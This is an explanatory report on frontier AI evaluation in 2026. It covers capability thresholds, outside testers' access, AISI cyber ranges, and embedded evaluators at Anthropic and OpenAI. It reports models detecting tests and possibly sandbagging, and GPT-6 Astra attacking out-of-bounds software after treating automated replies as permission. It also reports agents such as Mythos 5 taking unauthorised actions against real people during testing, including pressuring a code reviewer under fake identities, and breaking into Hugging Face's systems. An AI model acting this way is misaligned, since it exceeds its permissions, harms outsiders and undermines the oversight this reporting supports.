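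The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, but so few people finished that it could not rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a success rate about a quarter as high with AI to one more than two and a half times as high. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range was similarly wide.

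Other results suggested that the models helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Its members also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. They had more trouble with DNA assembly, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Results from computer-based tests look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory result suggests that such gains do not reliably carry over to physical work, which weakens any case for CB-1 based on question sets. The designation could still be right, because the models in the laboratory trial were at least a year older than Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic claims only that it cannot rule out the capability.

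### Novel weapons: a threshold judged not met

In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold at which a model could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to make novel weapons. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest contrary evidence came from an exercise on crop disease. Biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect plants against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three included a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

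Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But the sample was so small that, if the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart.

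The September decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on the weaknesses experts saw in the model. The biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, while nobody rated it equal to a world-leading expert. Anthropic reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, gave overconfident plans and sometimes misrepresented what published papers had found. Users often needed expertise to notice the mistakes, so the model could not replace an expert.

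That argument is good for someone working alone but weaker for the team in Anthropic's definition, which could hire ordinary scientists to check the model's work and might lack only the rare specialist. The generalists in the crop exercise were in roughly that position. The weaknesses may also have been worse in the helpful-only version that the experts used than in the finished model, and Anthropic says this possibility modestly reduced its confidence.

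Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text focused on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and that in May Anthropic changed the test to whether it could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. In its June system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. That finding would arguably have met the threshold as previously worded.

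An outside review on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticised the evidence. The finding depended on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it. The reviewers also suspected that the RNA task did not draw out the model's full ability. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, whose allowance of a million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) would cost a customer about $50.

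A developer may rank two models partly on a handful of test runs. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it the weaker model, partly because of three runs of a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work. With two failures in two runs, the upper bound on its true success rate is 78%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the experiment at scale. It had also seen Opus 5 learn less than Mythos 5 from earlier attempts at the RNA task. Anthropic released Opus 5 without the extra biology restrictions it had placed on Fable 5.

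### Why findings are getting weaker

Many tests are now saturated: the best models score at or near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model was well short of meaningfully speeding up research. Opus 5 beat the top human-based thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic no longer relies on the set for its decisions and did not run it for Mythos 5.1. Passing the tasks doesn't prove that a model has crossed the research threshold, so the company now depends more on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures that it mostly keeps private.

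Scoring rules can also change between models. In July, Anthropic's "high concern" level on the DNA task required a model to beat every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, it required the model to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens with every method.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention this. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the problem was not yet distorting results much, but expected later models to notice tests more often and mention them less. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam was more worried. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), he wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling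 them.

This affects tests of behaviour most directly, since a model could behave well only when it detects a test. To make its behaviour tests of Opus 5 harder to recognise, Anthropic used real company code and computing environments. A model that detects a test of ability could also deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

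Developers also have little time for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 within about three months, while the practical work in the laboratory trial alone took eight weeks and the results came out the following February. Outside testers can have even less time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release.

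When developers are uncertain whether a model has a dangerous capability, they can assume that it does, as Anthropic does for known weapons. Anthropic has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. This assumption protects the public if the model is dangerous, but it also gives the developer less reason to find out whether it is, and outsiders cannot treat the designation as a measurement.

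Anthropic does not apply the assumption to every threshold. It classified Mythos 5 and 5.1 as below CB-2 despite its doubts, but added safeguards to both. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have predicted which of these uncertain results Anthropic would count as meeting a threshold.

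## Outside testing of models before release

Developers choose their own tests and interpret their own uncertain results, so testing by outsiders is one of the few checks on their judgement. Most outside testing is voluntary, and the developer usually decides who may test a model, in what form and for how long.

### Who tests and on whose terms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to the defence institute RUSI's report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). AISI tests what models can do in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, how strong their safeguards are, and whether they stay within their instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work and has focused on national security since 2025.

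Private testers tend to specialise. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests models on biology, and the security firm Irregular tests them on hacking.

OpenAI describes its voluntary agreements with both government bodies in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' arrangements in 2025. The table shows the five that reported outside testing. The table's figure for Anthropic's access time comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

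| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Early snapshots | A week or less | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio | Version not trained to refuse, with no filters | Two to three weeks | Testers, after company review; no approval needed for independent tests of the released model |
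| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Ordinary model with filters off | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind, which writes the reports itself |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Version not trained to refuse, with no filters | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | Version not trained to refuse, with no filters | Not given | Testers, without approval, after release |

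The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Several entries in the table rely on the companies' own survey answers. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its testers, so nobody can confirm this with them. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after its own staff were already using the model widely, too late to inform the decision to allow that use.

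Some outside testers receive money or other benefits from AI companies, which complicates their relationships with those companies. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers. In a report quoted by NPR, METR disclosed that free computing and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also said that it takes no other payment from them and controls its own research methods.

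Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, distinguishes three purposes of outside testing: confirming the developer's work, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff it lacks. To confirm a result, testers may rerun the developer's evaluation, review its design or examine the reasoning behind a release. For this they need the developer's prompts, scoring rules and internal results, which developers do not always share. In 2025, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, which is much weaker evidence than seeing the results.

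### What access lets a tester find

Outside testers who use the ordinary interface meet the same refusals and filters as the public. Like the developer's own testers, they need a helpful-only version with the filters off to see what the model can do. Access to the model's raw reasoning also helps testers tell whether it failed a task or chose not to do it.

All of this is still black-box access, because the tester sees only what the model produces. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who samples 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text can often estimate how often such answers occur with far fewer samples. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting misses.

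Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, raw reasoning, snapshots, filters off, version not trained to refuse | Basic facts about training data and internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
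| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity and classifiers | Also full internal test reports and detailed training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant increases in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 feasible for developers, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's full internal access on a closed model. The levels are their interpretation of the EU's standard of "appropriate" access. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels but define them differently, placing raw reasoning at AL2.

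Testers can misread results when they lack information about a model. A tester who doesn't know the model's standing instructions, for example, may mistake an instructed refusal for inability. Government testers have sometimes received more information than others. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with documented weaknesses and classifier scores.

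Practice falls furthest short of the proposed levels on time. Twenty business days, or four weeks, is longer than OpenAI's longest access period for GPT-5. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit an agreed five business days, then received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

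With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot rerun those that fail. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows why extra analysis matters. CAISI found two security flaws that it first thought attackers could not exploit. After further study, it combined them with another attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws while testing the released version. Longer testing also has drawbacks, since the developer may have to delay the launch or may change the model before release.

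### The security case for limiting access

Developers have security reasons, as well as convenience, for restricting testers' access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. They rated the risk of theft as medium even for ordinary querying, because someone can train a copy on a model's answers. They rated the risk of theft and accidental exposure as high when testers can read the model's internals. They considered permission to change the internals the most dangerous overall, since an intruder could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour.

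The ratings are indicative judgements, and most of the supporting examples did not involve evaluators. In one example that came close, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The report recommends controls such as secure computing environments, logged sessions and credentials that expire automatically. These controls do not solve the problem of short deadlines, but they address many of the risks without denying access, which weakens the security argument for giving testers only an ordinary interface.

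### What government tests found

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into, to test whether it can carry out a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

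Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, but give only a rough idea of how often. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%, and for GPT-5.5 it is about 3% to 56%, so the runs cannot show which model is better. AISI published the Mythos Preview result about two months before Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.

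Before GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which some software was out of bounds. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally crossed the limits after AISI made them clearer.

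OpenAI's system card, published on release day, was more favourable. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73 across 54,218 tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in routine work but worse when a hard task gives it a reason to break the rules. AISI's test added information that OpenAI's average did not show. The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently than it would have on real systems.

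Socket had described AISI's test by 8 September, but AISI did not publish its own account until 28 September, 25 days after the model's release. Customers deciding whether to adopt the model in its first weeks did not have that account.

AISI then reported on a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December. It had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated company has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the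 difference from Sol is too large to be due to chance.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more internal access than intended. The result therefore does not show that the models could break into any well-defended company.

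The Zero Energy result does bear on OpenAI's critical cyber level. *Path to Astra* restates that a model can meet this level by attacking hardened targets in new ways when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tested something close to that, but AISI published the result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to inform the launch. The result could still support OpenAI's earlier decision to treat the model as critical.

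### When tests reached real systems

Testing a model at full strength can put people outside the test at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

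In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, though the activity had begun three days earlier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI accepted part of the blame, saying it had not reassessed the risk quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions also made some runs look impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents misbehaved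 in some correctly configured runs too.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber evaluations, because an outside supplier's misconfigured test environment was connected to the open internet. A private testing firm reported further cases on 4 August, the same day AISI disclosed its own, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

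Hurel and colleagues published their risk ratings two months before the July incidents and limited them to harm that people cause or enable. The incidents showed a different danger. A trustworthy tester with legitimate access can still lose control of what the model does, so better vetting of testers would not have prevented the incidents.

AISI responded by tightening its control of internet access, building live monitoring and adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It ran the Zero Energy range with the internet off. That range also had a configuration error, but this time the error could only distort the result.

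## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Outside testers who get a model for a few days before release can report what it did in their tests, but they usually can't see how the company trained it, how staff use it, or whether the company's safety argument fits its private evidence. METR began publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices.

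### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An evaluator reviews a risk report by reading the developer's argument and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's first review, from 28 October 2025, covered a trial report on sabotage, the risk that a model would covertly work against the people using it. The evidence METR listed from the report included tests of ability, an audit of the model's behaviour and observations of models already in use.

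In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). It also tried to mark everywhere its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Someone who has read only the public version of a report cannot tell whether the redacted passages would weaken its argument, so it helps to have an outsider read both versions.

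The review published in May was much more critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of its model, but METR thought it was weak evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. Its own earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

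In a review, the evaluator responds to claims the developer has chosen to make. METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing several companies on its own questions. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. According to its *Featured Research*, METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

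### The first visits to OpenAI

In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each embedded one researcher at OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR staff member had done similar work at Anthropic in March, spending three weeks attacking part of that company's monitoring.

The outside researchers at OpenAI could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. CNA reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

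OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad summary was published on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. The pilot improved OpenAI's security, but outsiders learned little about how serious the weaknesses had been.

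METR and Redwood also investigated a serious incident at OpenAI that summer. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation grew from a planned two days on site to six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

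OpenAI redacted non-public information from the public report, according to The Indian Express, which carried a Reuters account. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced what they wrote and redacted. An evaluator can therefore soften a report without contractual pressure, because it hopes to be invited back.

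### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement with President Trump. It included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

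In a public letter, evaluators asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

In private, the companies asked for much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

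By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the usual redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

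The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though according to METR's *Updates*, it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. Using company devices on company premises, as in the July pilot, reduces the risk of theft. Evaluators can still remember what they read, so the companies also have a reason to care where they work next.

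### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

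NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. In the first tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The third adds employee-like access and has publication rights similar to the second.

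SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a trial review of the previous report. Once this review is done, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture, will work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, but their arrangement was still at an early stage in mid-October.

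The tiers let a company get to know an evaluator before trusting it with more. However, a first-tier evaluator may hesitate to write a harsh report when the company can block publication and will also decide whether the evaluator moves up a tier.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first group of outside assessors on 16 November, and each has a different task. Apollo Research will look for "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

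METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI will let METR sample versions of the model saved during the run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. Within those limits, METR will set its own priorities. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

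Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and it makes Goodfire's role weak as an independent check, though still useful for safety.

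The table compares the July pilot with the three later arrangements whose terms are public in most detail.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November | Transluce at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One from each | Six | Six | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Three weeks | Not given | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
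| Systems open to them | Internal code and documentation | Much the same as for Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, saved training versions, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers |
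| Payment | METR takes none; Redwood's terms not given | None | Not given | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who approves publication | Both sides agreed to a broad summary only | METR decides; Anthropic has no veto over its findings | Apollo publishes two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
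| Grounds for redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to disclose redactions | No | Yes, and to dispute them publicly | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | Can say if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Dispute path | Not given | Public objection | Not given | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board safety committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

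The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially restrictive. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work with at least one such model but will publish results only about released models. The public will therefore learn least about models OpenAI may already be using internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has oversight duties, will still receive the complete findings.

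Apollo's rule on what employees tell it is also unusual. Apollo can publish a problem an employee describes only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account that only employees can give by refusing to confirm it.

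### What redaction removes

METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much can be lost through redaction. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because it was using AI in its own research.

Under the terms of that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could still publish the conclusions. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprinted part of the report in German, METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

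METR included a table of important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz complained that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers could see that METR had found no major bottleneck, but could not check its reasoning.

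METR commented that the report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss, because another expert might reasonably reach a different conclusion, but none outside the two organisations could assess the redacted evidence.

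Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

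That is a serious argument against publishing the details, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding them. It is a less convincing argument against letting anyone else check them. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government body read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

The public still learned something from the redacted report that it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. After reading the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, along with other internal data, METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

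McCandlish said that this study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally protected information and details of model architecture. If Anthropic interprets those categories strictly, METR should be able to publish much more of its evidence next time. The first report under the new terms will show whether facts about training methods or research speed count as architecture.

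### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics said OpenAI's programme fell well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators who can only request particular documents have to know or guess that those documents exist.

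Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and could choose which staff they spoke to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the magazine's objections. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

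OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

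The reply defends the programme as a first step but does not show that it meets the pledge. Transluce wrote that its own arrangement is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, a restriction that a colleague would not normally face. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors.

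A later round could bring OpenAI closer to the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will also report what access it requested during the pilot and what OpenAI refused, which will help outsiders judge whether the limits mattered.

### Money, selection and small teams

METR relies on donations and takes nothing from AI companies except free computing and model access. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a company's goodwill would harm it less than it would most small non-profits. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for example by owning no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it.

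Other business interests can compromise an evaluator even if it charges nothing for the assessment. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company whose client might buy it has a reason to keep that client happy. Faculty's parent, Accenture, makes money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

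The companies also decide who may assess them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She argued that developers have leverage over what evaluators report because they control the access evaluators need. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic granted it the deepest access five months after METR had publicly rejected the reasoning in one of the company's risk reports. METR then criticised Anthropic again in November. But METR is unusually well funded and well known. A new evaluator that needs its first contract is in a weaker position, and Anthropic's rules give it less freedom to publish.

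Even the best-placed evaluators have few staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its programme to the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while METR's six would struggle to keep up with the internal documents and design their own tests at the same time.

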